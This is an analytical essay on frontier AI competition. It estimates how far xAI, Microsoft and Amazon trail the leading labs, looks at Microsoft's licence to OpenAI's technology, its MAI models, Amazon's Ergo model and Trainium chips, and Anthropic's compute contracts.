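On 10 November Musk admitted that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks. In late September Musk had said that xAI would reach that level in two to three months. More than six weeks later, the day after Anthropic released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, he again said two or three months. His target date had moved back by about as much time as had passed.

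Musk's forecasts about data centres have been more accurate than his forecasts about models. xAI put 100,000 chips into a factory within months, and Colossus 2 grew to hundreds of thousands of chips, although it opened smaller than he said. A reader who discounted all his predictions equally would underestimate xAI's future compute.

In late September Grok 4.7 was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. If the leading models kept gaining 2 to 3 points a month, as they did during parts of 2026, xAI would need to gain 24 to 30 points in six months to draw level, or 4 to 5 a month. It managed that pace between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, but then gained only about 2 points with Grok 4.7, and Grok 4.8 was still in training two months after Musk's announcement. The scores come from slightly different versions of the index, but they suggest that xAI was slowing down rather than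 accelerating when Musk made his forecast. xAI therefore looks unlikely to take first place by late March while the leading labs keep advancing.

The forecast would be much easier to meet if the leading labs had stopped in late September. xAI would then have needed to gain only the 12 points, which would take about three months at its summer pace or seven at Grok 4.7's pace. After that, its progress would depend heavily on how well it used Colossus 2. A single training building with 220,000 GB300s could repeat all the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 26 days at 40% of its theoretical speed. At the 11% that Mirae Asset reported for Colossus 1, the same work would take 96 days. Better training software could therefore help xAI more than two more buildings of the same size.

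## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and its own models

Meta, xAI and Amazon would each have to reach the frontier by training their own models, but Microsoft might not, because it has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. None of the other three appears to have anything comparable. Microsoft's own general-purpose models are probably further behind than Meta's or xAI's, but if OpenAI stopped training, Microsoft could perhaps build on OpenAI's last model instead.

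### What the licence covers

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. The main terms of Microsoft's current licence date from 28 October 2025, when the companies rewrote their agreement so that OpenAI could become a public benefit corporation. They amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. Both companies published matching summaries of the 2025 terms (Microsoft 2025; OpenAI 2025) and of the 2026 amendment (Microsoft 2026; OpenAI, *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*).

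| OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's rights, October 2025 | Change announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Same end date, but no longer exclusive |
| Model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft keeps its rights | None |
| Confidential research methods, and models meant only for research or internal use | Until 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that comes first | None |
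| Data centre hardware and software | Microsoft keeps its rights | None |
| Consumer devices | No rights | None |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do most work at least as well as people. A company that has a model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and code can run the model and adjust it. The research methods are more useful for building the next model because they include how OpenAI trained the last one.

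Lockwood points out that the companies' summary doesn't clearly separate research methods from everything else. Models meant only for internal use count as research, but model weights in general do not. A model that OpenAI finished but held back, as it did in late September 2026, could fall into either group. Microsoft probably has rights to it either way, but those rights would last two years longer if it counts as an ordinary model.

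Losing exclusivity doesn't reduce Microsoft's own rights. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* explains that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaking its agreement with Microsoft. Amazon, which has said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, could in principle get the same licence, but there is no sign that it has.

### The clauses on artificial general intelligence

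Under the October terms, OpenAI could declare that it had built AGI, and an independent panel of experts would check the claim. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods, but it would keep its licence to the models.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged, and Microsoft still described its licence as exclusive. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) concluded from this wording that, as far as he could tell, the AGI clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, agreed.

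They are probably right about the money, and Microsoft has given up exclusivity anyway. But the new wording applies only to the revenue payments. Neither company has said whether a finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, the access that matters most to a company trying to build the next model.

Microsoft is also free to train its own frontier models. Since October 2025, it has been able to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if it uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay below certain compute thresholds. The companies have not published the thresholds, but describe them as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". They also haven't said whether "size" means the total FLOP in a training run or the number of chips.

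The compute thresholds probably leave Microsoft plenty of room. If the limit were ten times the estimated compute for xAI's Grok 4, Microsoft could run 200,000 Blackwell chips at 40% of their theoretical speed for more than nine months before reaching it. It would have less room if the count included the compute OpenAI spent on the model Microsoft started from.

### Whether Microsoft could continue from OpenAI's last model

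Microsoft could probably continue training from an OpenAI model, at least one that OpenAI had released. It has rights to the weights and to the code for fine-tuning them. A limit on the compute Microsoft can use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology would also make little sense if Microsoft weren't allowed to develop AGI with it. Neither summary includes a term that ends the licence if OpenAI stops training. Microsoft already offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, so it may not need OpenAI to hand anything over.

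Microsoft's rights are partly uncertain because the companies have published only summaries of the licence. Fine-tuning usually means a modest adjustment to a finished model. Months of further pre-training or reinforcement learning are a much larger change, and Microsoft's right to do that is an inference from the compute thresholds. The summaries also don't mention training data. Without OpenAI's data and training environments, Microsoft would have to continue the training with its own, which might weaken some of the model's skills while improving others. A law that stopped all developers would also override any private contract.

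Microsoft would also have a financial reason to hesitate. Its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI was valued at about $135 billion in October 2025. Using OpenAI's weights to build a competing product while OpenAI had paused development would reduce the value of that stake, though this alone probably wouldn't decide whether Microsoft did it.

The licence would help Microsoft match the frontier much more than push it forward, which would depend more on how good Microsoft's own researchers are. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused for 24 months, and Microsoft needed two months to get its own training going on OpenAI's last model. If Microsoft then advanced at half the leading labs' former speed, the frontier would end up 13 months behind where it would have been without a pause, compared with 15 months if Microsoft had needed six months to start. If Microsoft managed only a quarter of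 their former speed, the delay would be 18.5 months, even if it started after two months.

### Suleyman, Farhadi and the aim of self-sufficiency

Mustafa Suleyman has run Microsoft AI since March 2024. He co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and later led the start-up Inflection. According to Verdict's *Will Microsoft's AI investment pay off?*, he took charge of the Copilot assistant and the Bing search engine, and oversaw an early in-house model called MAI-1. In March 2026, Microsoft moved the Copilot work to a new combined team so that Suleyman could focus on building models in a superintelligence unit.

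Ali Farhadi leads the superintelligence team. He used to run the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and Microsoft has hired several of its researchers. Ai2 publishes the data and code behind its language models as well as the weights. Its researchers have therefore worked on the whole process of making a model, which is useful to a company building its own. But they had far less compute than a frontier training run needs.

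Farhadi told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency is the team's long-term mission. This appeals partly because Microsoft loses its rights to OpenAI's research methods by 2030 and to OpenAI's models after 2032, and until then it depends on a partner that also sells to the same business customers. But a company can be self-sufficient with models that are just good enough for its products. Exame (2026) reports that chief executive Satya Nadella told investors in July that every model is replaceable. That is a reason to have several suppliers, but not necessarily to have the best model.

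### MAI-Thinking-1, trained without other companies' models

Microsoft trained MAI-1, an early in-house model, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Lockwood in *MAI-1*. The leading labs were already using larger clusters by then. Microsoft's current line of models began in June 2026 with MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

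Microsoft trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code, and then on another 3.55 trillion chosen to strengthen science, mathematics and programming. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* describes how the company next fine-tuned separate copies of the model into specialists and distilled them into a single model. Finally, Microsoft used reinforcement learning to teach that model to reason. The post-training data included more than 5 million questions in science and mathematics and more than 160,000 in coding.

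Microsoft distilled only from its own specialist models. It also chose not to pre-train on text written by language models, and tried to filter such text out of the data it collected (Microsoft AI, 2026). This is a slower way to catch up than copying a stronger model, but it better prepares Microsoft to move past the frontier if the frontier stopped advancing.

MAI-Thinking-1 was well behind the frontier. Microsoft said that it matched leading models on important programming tests and that people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons that Microsoft ran. But The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged it roughly level, on published benchmarks, with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model that was about six months old at the time. Microsoft could have downloaded a comparable model for free, so its main gain from MAI-Thinking-1 was practice in building models.

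Microsoft could have trained its models without distillation and still had OpenAI's help. It has had rights to OpenAI's confidential methods throughout, and it hasn't said whether its own models use them. If they do, some of Microsoft's apparent research ability is really OpenAI's, and Microsoft would get no new methods from OpenAI once OpenAI stopped doing the research.

### How much compute MAI-Base-2 took

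On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it uses 80 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September.

Those numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the training compute. A GB200 chip can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and 38 days is 3.28 million seconds. If the chips achieved 40% of their theoretical speed, the run took

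16,000 × (3.28 × 10⁶) × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 40% is an assumption and may be too high. Microsoft trained the previous base model, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 chips of the same type for 459 hours, according to Lockwood. By the 6ND rule, that run used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 19% of what the chips could theoretically have done in that time. At 19%, training MAI-Base-2 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

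The two compute estimates also imply different amounts of training text. Dividing each by six times the 80 billion active parameters gives 110 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation and about 52 trillion at 19%. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Base-1. If it still avoided text written by AI, 110 trillion tokens would have been very hard to collect without repeating a lot of material, so the lower estimate seems somewhat more likely. Training at a lower numerical precision could raise the estimate, because the chips are faster at it.

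| Model | Estimated training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1, 2026 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-2, 2026 | 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

By this measure, MAI-Base-2 took about as much compute to train as Meta's best model from 2024, and Grok 4 took ten to twenty times as much. The Grok 4 estimate probably includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so the comparison is a little unfair. Even so, Microsoft's run was small by 2026 standards. It used 16,000 chips, about 3% of the number Musk said were at Colossus 2 in September.

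That is fairly good for Microsoft's prospects. It had increased its training compute four to eight times in one generation, and a company of its size could afford another increase of that order. But Suleyman's team has to compete for Microsoft's chips with its cloud customers, including OpenAI, which in October 2025 contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

### Suleyman's comparison with OpenAI's base model

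On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told Microsoft employees that the company now had "a stronger pre-trained base model" than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had used a quarter of the compute. Mint, citing Business Insider, reports that Microsoft had compared the models privately, using technical information about OpenAI's model. Microsoft declined to comment on the report, and OpenAI did not respond.

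If the estimate of a quarter is right, the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol took between 1 and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Microsoft is better placed than most outsiders to know the actual figure.

凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) also reports Suleyman as saying that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's computation. Microsoft's published claim, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, is that pre-training was 4 to 12 times more efficient than for DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. Suleyman's figure matches only the top of that wide range, so it summarizes the claim poorly. The ratio compares how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same result, and doesn't mean that Microsoft's whole run was 12 times smaller.

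Better evidence on the comparison with OpenAI came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of several OpenAI base models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers compare base models by log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of n tokens it is

−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

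where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0, but no model can reach that on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

Suleyman responded by publishing, with OpenAI's permission, a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 on the same test. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability the model typically gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

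| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Microsoft's model divides text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI's recent models, so their scores are directly comparable. The comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is less certain because those models divide text differently. Microsoft ran the test itself, but OpenAI has the same data and could easily expose a false claim.

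Suleyman's conclusion also changed. In October he called Microsoft's model stronger than the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, but in November he put it "in the same ballpark", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He may have relied on a different test in October, or been more careful in public than with his own staff. The November claim is safer to accept, and it is still impressive if Microsoft really used only a quarter of the compute.

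The test probably suits Microsoft's model, however. Pachocki's data came from OpenAI's internal codebase, so the scores measure how well each model predicts code. More than half the training data for Microsoft's previous base model was code. If Microsoft kept a similar mix, MAI-Base-2 could match OpenAI's model on this test and still be worse at predicting ordinary prose or scientific papers.

The OpenAI base model that Microsoft had matched was also at least two months old by then, and OpenAI had since surpassed it. Nadella was comparing a Microsoft model with GPT-5.6 in July, a month before Microsoft started training MAI-Base-2. By November OpenAI had base models well below 0.8, the level below which Pachocki says new abilities in mathematics and computer security appeared.

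### Why a good base model is only part of the work

OpenAI's scores are also the clearest evidence that base models don't determine how good the finished models are. As thezvi notes, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same. But GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from post-training, especially teaching models to reason at length. Pachocki points out that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its log-perplexity.

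A good base model makes post-training more productive, and OpenAI has shown that a base at roughly this level can support a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft still has to do the post-training. In late November it was training MAI-Base-2 with Rocket, its own reinforcement learning software, which it says can keep a run going for weeks or months on thousands of chips.

Microsoft built Rocket partly to solve a technical problem with reinforcement learning runs of that length. Developers normally use one program to generate the model's attempts at a task and another to update the model. If the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words, each update is slightly wrong, and the errors add up over months. Rocket is meant to keep the two programs consistent and to recover from broken chips without restarting the run.

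Microsoft says the model in training recently passed Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined reasoning benchmark and should pass GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*. The benchmark is Microsoft's own mix of public and private tests, so nobody else can check the result. By then Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5.

If the forecast holds, Microsoft will match GPT-5.6 Sol in December, at least five months after OpenAI had it. Rocket's results therefore suggest a lag of roughly five to eight months for a general-purpose model that Microsoft has not yet released. That range is narrower than the public rankings allowed, but an independent test after the release could easily change the estimate, as The Decoder's look at MAI-Thinking-1 did in June.

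### The models of November 2026

While that work continued, Microsoft announced a set of specialised models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. The Indian Express and InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) report the company's claims about them.

| Model | Purpose | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Everyday programming | 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the cost, and 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's at 40% |
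| MAI Code 2 Flash | Routine programming in large volumes | Matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Finding software flaws, for selected customers | Beats GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task |
| MAI Image 2.7 | Making and editing pictures | First in image editing |

Microsoft also built an office model, MAI Work Flash, on MAI Code 2 Flash to help with Excel formulas, Word documents and conversations in Teams. The set also included two speech models. In a blind comparison of user interfaces and visualisations, people preferred MAI Code 2's work to GPT-6 Sol's 64% of the time.

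The Indian Express cautions that Microsoft chose the benchmarks and that promotional discounts may explain some of the price advantage. The 96% figure may also overstate how close the models are. If Opus 5.5 solved 85 out of 100 tasks, a model with 96% of its score would solve about 82 and fail about 18, compared with 15 for Opus 5.5. The extra failures would probably be among the hardest tasks.

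Judging by Microsoft's own numbers, its tests don't seem to separate strong models very well. If the two percentages for MAI Code 2 come from the same tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 98% as high as Opus 5.5 on them, compared with 95% on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. The index covers more than programming, so this is only weak evidence, but a test that understates the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would also understate Microsoft's gap. No independent test seems to have confirmed the claims about MAI Code 2 yet.

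The claims about cost are easier to believe, though the savings may be smaller than Microsoft says. A small model trained on one kind of task can often match a large general model on that task, and is nearly always cheaper. Microsoft has focused on cheap models for common tasks all year. In June it said that a model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while running up to ten times more efficiently. It also lets customers train MAI models on their own work, in what Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* calls "training gyms for AI", and plans to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to trusted partners.

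This is a sensible business, but most of it does little to advance the frontier. Nadella wrote in November that "Outcome per dollar is the frontier," which may well be true for a company with hundreds of millions of office users. An AI that writes good Excel formulas for a tenth of the price is very valuable, but it would not help Microsoft find the next improvement in a general model if OpenAI stopped looking for one. MAI-Base-2 might help, because Microsoft intends to turn it into a general-purpose frontier model and has so far used very little of the compute it could devote to it.

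## Amazon's Nova models and Trainium chips

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026. That is roughly 50% more than Meta plans, though part of it pays for warehouses and delivery. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, but its models have been much less impressive than its computing hardware. Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, quotes Peter DeSantis, who runs both the models and the chips, as saying in June that the models "haven't been at the frontier". He hoped to close the gap in a year.

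### The Nova family

Amazon introduced the first Nova models in December 2024 at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah et al., 2025) describes five of them. Micro handles only text, Lite and Pro also accept images and video, Canvas generates images, and Reel generates videos. Nova Premier followed in April 2025. Amazon described Premier as its most capable model and also intended it as a teacher that customers could use to distill their own versions of the smaller models.

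LabIndex, an unofficial directory of AI developers, lists Nova Premier with a score of 19 on the Artificial Analysis index. This is probably on the same 2026 scale as Llama 4 Maverick's score of 18. If so, Amazon's best model in April 2025 was about as good as Maverick, the model that led Meta to rebuild its AI organisation.

Amazon released Nova 2 in December 2025. Two of its four models, Lite and Pro, can reason at length before answering, a technique OpenAI had introduced about 15 months earlier. Omni produces both text and images, and Sonic holds spoken conversations. Amazon reported at launch that Nova 2 Pro matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18. These counts include ties and don't show how large the losses were.

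Artificial Analysis found that Nova 2 Pro had improved a lot but still placed it behind the leaders. The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* (2025) reports that the model gained 30 points on the index and a full run of the tests cost $662, compared with $817 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro. Sonic did better against its competitors, coming second to a Google model on 1,000 spoken questions.

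In his first interview as head of AI, DeSantis said that AI "has a cost problem", according to Mint's *Amazon tries its low-cost approach to winning the AI race*, and Amazon intended to use its own chips to build models more cheaply than its competitors. It also sold customisation through Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data at several stages of training. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Reddit, Sony and Booking.com among the early customers. By June 2026, 50,000 business customers had adopted Nova 2, according to Clubic's *Amazon estime avoir enfin rattrapé une partie de son retard dans l'IA* (2026). Amazon could therefore build a useful business on models well short of the frontier.

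Amazon has since stopped developing most of its Nova models. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that work has ended on Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, although existing customers can still use them. Amazon is moving the people and money to a single new line of large models.

### Who leads the research

Amazon created its artificial general intelligence group in 2023 under Rohit Prasad, previously the head scientist for its Alexa assistant. In June 2024 it hired David Luan and other researchers from Adept, a start-up that made software agents, and Luan went on to run a San Francisco laboratory called the AGI Lab. That August it hired Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for teaching robots by reinforcement learning, from the robotics start-up Covariant.

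In December 2025 Amazon announced that Prasad would leave. DeSantis took over a combined group for AI models, chips and quantum computing. He had been at Amazon since 1998 and had led much of its cloud infrastructure and chip design, so his experience was in building computers rather than training models. Amazon later closed the AGI Lab and laid off staff.

Abbeel now leads Amazon's frontier research group, Frontier Model Research. His reputation as a scientist is much stronger than Amazon's in language models, and his speciality is central to post-training. But a frontier developer needs many people who have already trained very large models, and Amazon is not known to have tried to hire on the scale that Meta did in 2025.

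### Ergo, the first model from the new group

The group released its first model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. DeSantis told the re:Invent audience that Amazon "did go quiet for a little while" because it needed time to retool, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that the work took about six months. That is quick for a group's first model.

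Ergo is a text-only mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Each layer uses eight of its 256 experts for any one token, plus one expert that processes every token, for a total of 55 billion active parameters. If Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did with MAI-Base-1, the 6ND rule gives about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The token count is a guess, but even with three times as many tokens, the run would have used less compute than Meta's largest Llama 3 run in 2024.

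The base model seems good for its size. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that it scored 0.1559 on code it had not seen, while the base of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 0.1564. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.3% is close to a tie. Amazon ran the test itself, using the measure OpenAI proposed for base models but dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens. The result cannot be compared with Microsoft's 0.819, which uses different units and code.

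Amazon's tests of the finished model give conflicting results. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks, compared with 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo still scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026). On Amazon's private test, however, Ergo scored 20 percentage points lower than Opus 5.5 and failed more than twice as many tasks as it did.

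The private test is probably the better guide to how far Ergo is from the frontier, because Amazon kept the questions out of training. It is less useful for comparing Ergo with Kimi, because Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses. Ergo beat Kimi on that test but lost to it on DeepSWE and two other coding benchmarks. If the two models are about equal, Ergo is roughly 12 points behind the leaders' October level on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi scored 46 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. That fits the earlier estimate of a 4 to 12 month lag, although Ergo may do worse outside programming.

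Anyone can download Ergo and use it commercially. Ron Diamant, who designs Amazon's chips, told The Korea Times that no American company with Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model (*Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*, 2026). According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), DeSantis said that customers wanted American ones because they were unsure about the security of foreign models and about keeping access to them. These are good reasons for Amazon to fill a gap in the market, even without the best model. Open weights would also matter in a pause, because if Amazon passed the frontier and kept releasing its weights, every other developer, including the Chinese ones, could start from the new model.

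### How Trainium differs from Nvidia's chips

Trainium is Amazon's own family of AI chips, which it rents to cloud customers and uses itself. The third generation is now in service. Nvidia links every chip in a server to every other through switches, but SemiAnalysis describes the network of the second-generation Trainium2 as a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around and in which each chip has direct links only to its neighbours. In the 64-chip version, a 4 × 4 × 4 grid, data may need six hops to reach the furthest chip.

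A torus saves the cost of switches and works well when software can assign work so that the chips exchanging the most data are next to one another. That is harder with a mixture-of-experts model, because any token may have to go to an expert on a distant chip. Google's TPUs use a similar layout in much larger groups, so the design can support frontier training. Trainium4 will be able to use Nvidia's connection technology, which would let Amazon combine Trainium and Nvidia chips.

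Anthropic has done the most important training on Trainium. In late 2025 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said Anthropic was using more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips to build its next Claude models, Liberal.gr's *Trainium 3* reports. Amazon then had just over a million in production. Odyssey, a start-up whose models simulate physical surroundings, trained its latest model on Trainium3 and reported 3.5 times the performance per dollar, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026). *HLAT* describes a language model that Amazon's researchers pre-trained on Trainium.

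Amazon used Trainium alongside other chips to post-train Ergo. It would have had every reason to advertise a large model pre-trained entirely on its own chips, so it may well have used Nvidia's for that stage.

### Why software and experience matter

A chip's theoretical speed is useful only if software can keep the chip busy. Programmers break a model's calculations into many small routines and decide which data each part of the chip should hold and when. Most of the industry has written these routines for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and has spent years debugging them. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck considers attracting developers to Trainium as important to Amazon as making the chip faster.

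Suppose a Trainium chip offers 30% more theoretical speed per dollar than an Nvidia chip, roughly the advantage DeSantis claims for Trainium2. A developer who gets 40% of an Nvidia chip's theoretical speed would need at least 31% from Trainium to break even. A team new to the chip could easily fall below that, and each week it spends rewriting routines delays its experiments. Amazon says Trainium can sustain 80% utilisation over long runs without overheating, but that claim seems to be about heat and power rather than how well the software uses the chip.

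DeSantis makes a related argument for designing chips and models together. If model designers don't know what a chip will do well until it arrives, he says, they start the necessary research months too late. His combined group could avoid that delay. So far, though, the people with the most experience training frontier models on Trainium work at Anthropic. Amazon's chip engineers have presumably learned a lot from them about the hardware, but much less about improving models.

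Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3SR, does little for pre-training. It holds a model's parameters in fast on-chip memory and is used only to generate the answer, one token at a time, after ordinary Trainium3 chips have processed the prompt. It raises Ergo's speed from about 400 tokens a second to 2,200. This could help with reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating long attempts at tasks, but Amazon is selling the chip as a way to answer customers faster.

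Trainium4 is for training as well, and Amazon expects it in the second half of 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) reports a target of ten times Trainium3's speed in four-bit arithmetic and five times its memory bandwidth. Developers usually train at higher precision, so the speed gain for training may be smaller.

### How much compute Amazon could use itself

Garman said at re:Invent that Amazon installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, or about 6,200 a day. At that rate, Amazon would need less than three days to install as many chips as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2, and about five weeks to match one of xAI's 220,000-chip training buildings. Amazon also plans to add 2 million Nvidia chips over two years.

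A frontier training run would cost a very small fraction of Amazon's budget. Repeating Grok 4's training would take about 140 million chip-hours on Nvidia's Blackwell chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $420 million, or 0.2% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Failed runs and small trials might multiply the cost by ten, which Amazon could still afford.

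Most of the chips already have customers, however. In June, DeSantis said Trainium2 was sold out and Trainium3 nearly so, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the largest buyers. Amazon doesn't appear to publish how many chips it keeps for its own research. It makes money immediately from the chips it rents out, but makes nothing from those Abbeel's group uses until the group produces a model people will pay for. Amazon could build more capacity, and it says the time from signing a lease to having a site ready has fallen from about 30 months to 12. During a two-year pause, it could therefore prepare sites for its own training without taking chips from customers.

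### Why Amazon trails, and what a pause would change

A shortage of senior researchers explains Amazon's lag better than its late start does, because xAI started in the same year as Amazon's AI group and still reached the top of one index for a while. But Meta largely fixed its own shortage in a year by paying enormous salaries, which Amazon could also afford.

Amazon had less reason to try because it already had an excellent business selling access to other companies' models. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* describes it as mostly a host for those models until this week. Valora Analitik reports that spending on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells this access, rose more than tenfold in 2026, and that Amazon's chip business brings in over $25 billion a year. A customer who prefers Claude to Nova still pays Amazon. This probably explains why Amazon divided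 its effort among so many cheap models for so long, though it can't be the whole explanation, since Amazon also hired Luan and Abbeel and named a group after artificial general intelligence.

A pause by the leading labs would almost automatically make up for Amazon's late start. It might also help Amazon hire researchers from the paused labs, although Meta, xAI and Microsoft would be competing for them too.

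The effect on Amazon's incentives is harder to predict. A new model can now be out of date within weeks, which makes a huge training run a poor investment for a company that can sell its competitors' models instead. If the top labs paused, a model that matched theirs would stay valuable for much longer. But Amazon could keep selling the paused labs' existing models without paying for any research, and it has invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI.

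More time alone would not give Amazon research depth. Judging by Ergo, Abbeel's group seems able to build a competent model quickly using methods that other developers had already shown to work. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon plans to train larger models next. Comparing those with Ergo should show how fast the group is improving, which nobody can judge from a single release. DeSantis has set a deadline of June 2027 for reaching the frontier.

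## Who owns the computers OpenAI and Anthropic train on

Amazon rents most of its AI chips to customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest. Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rent computers to labs they compete with. If those labs stopped training, they might not need all of these chips, and the owners could perhaps use them to overtake the labs. The contracts make this unlikely for Amazon and Microsoft, because Anthropic has to pay them for years whether or not it uses the capacity. SpaceX could realistically do it, because either side can end its contracts at fairly short notice.

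### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic disclosed the main terms in its October prospectus and raised some of the amounts in November. The table takes the exit terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and the amended minimums from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Owner | Chips | Amount and period | When Anthropic can leave |
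|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a similar breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
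| Google | TPUs, Google's own AI chips | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent on five-year leases | Only on default |
| Nscale and Lambda | Nvidia | Up to about $86 billion, into 2033 and 2034 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |

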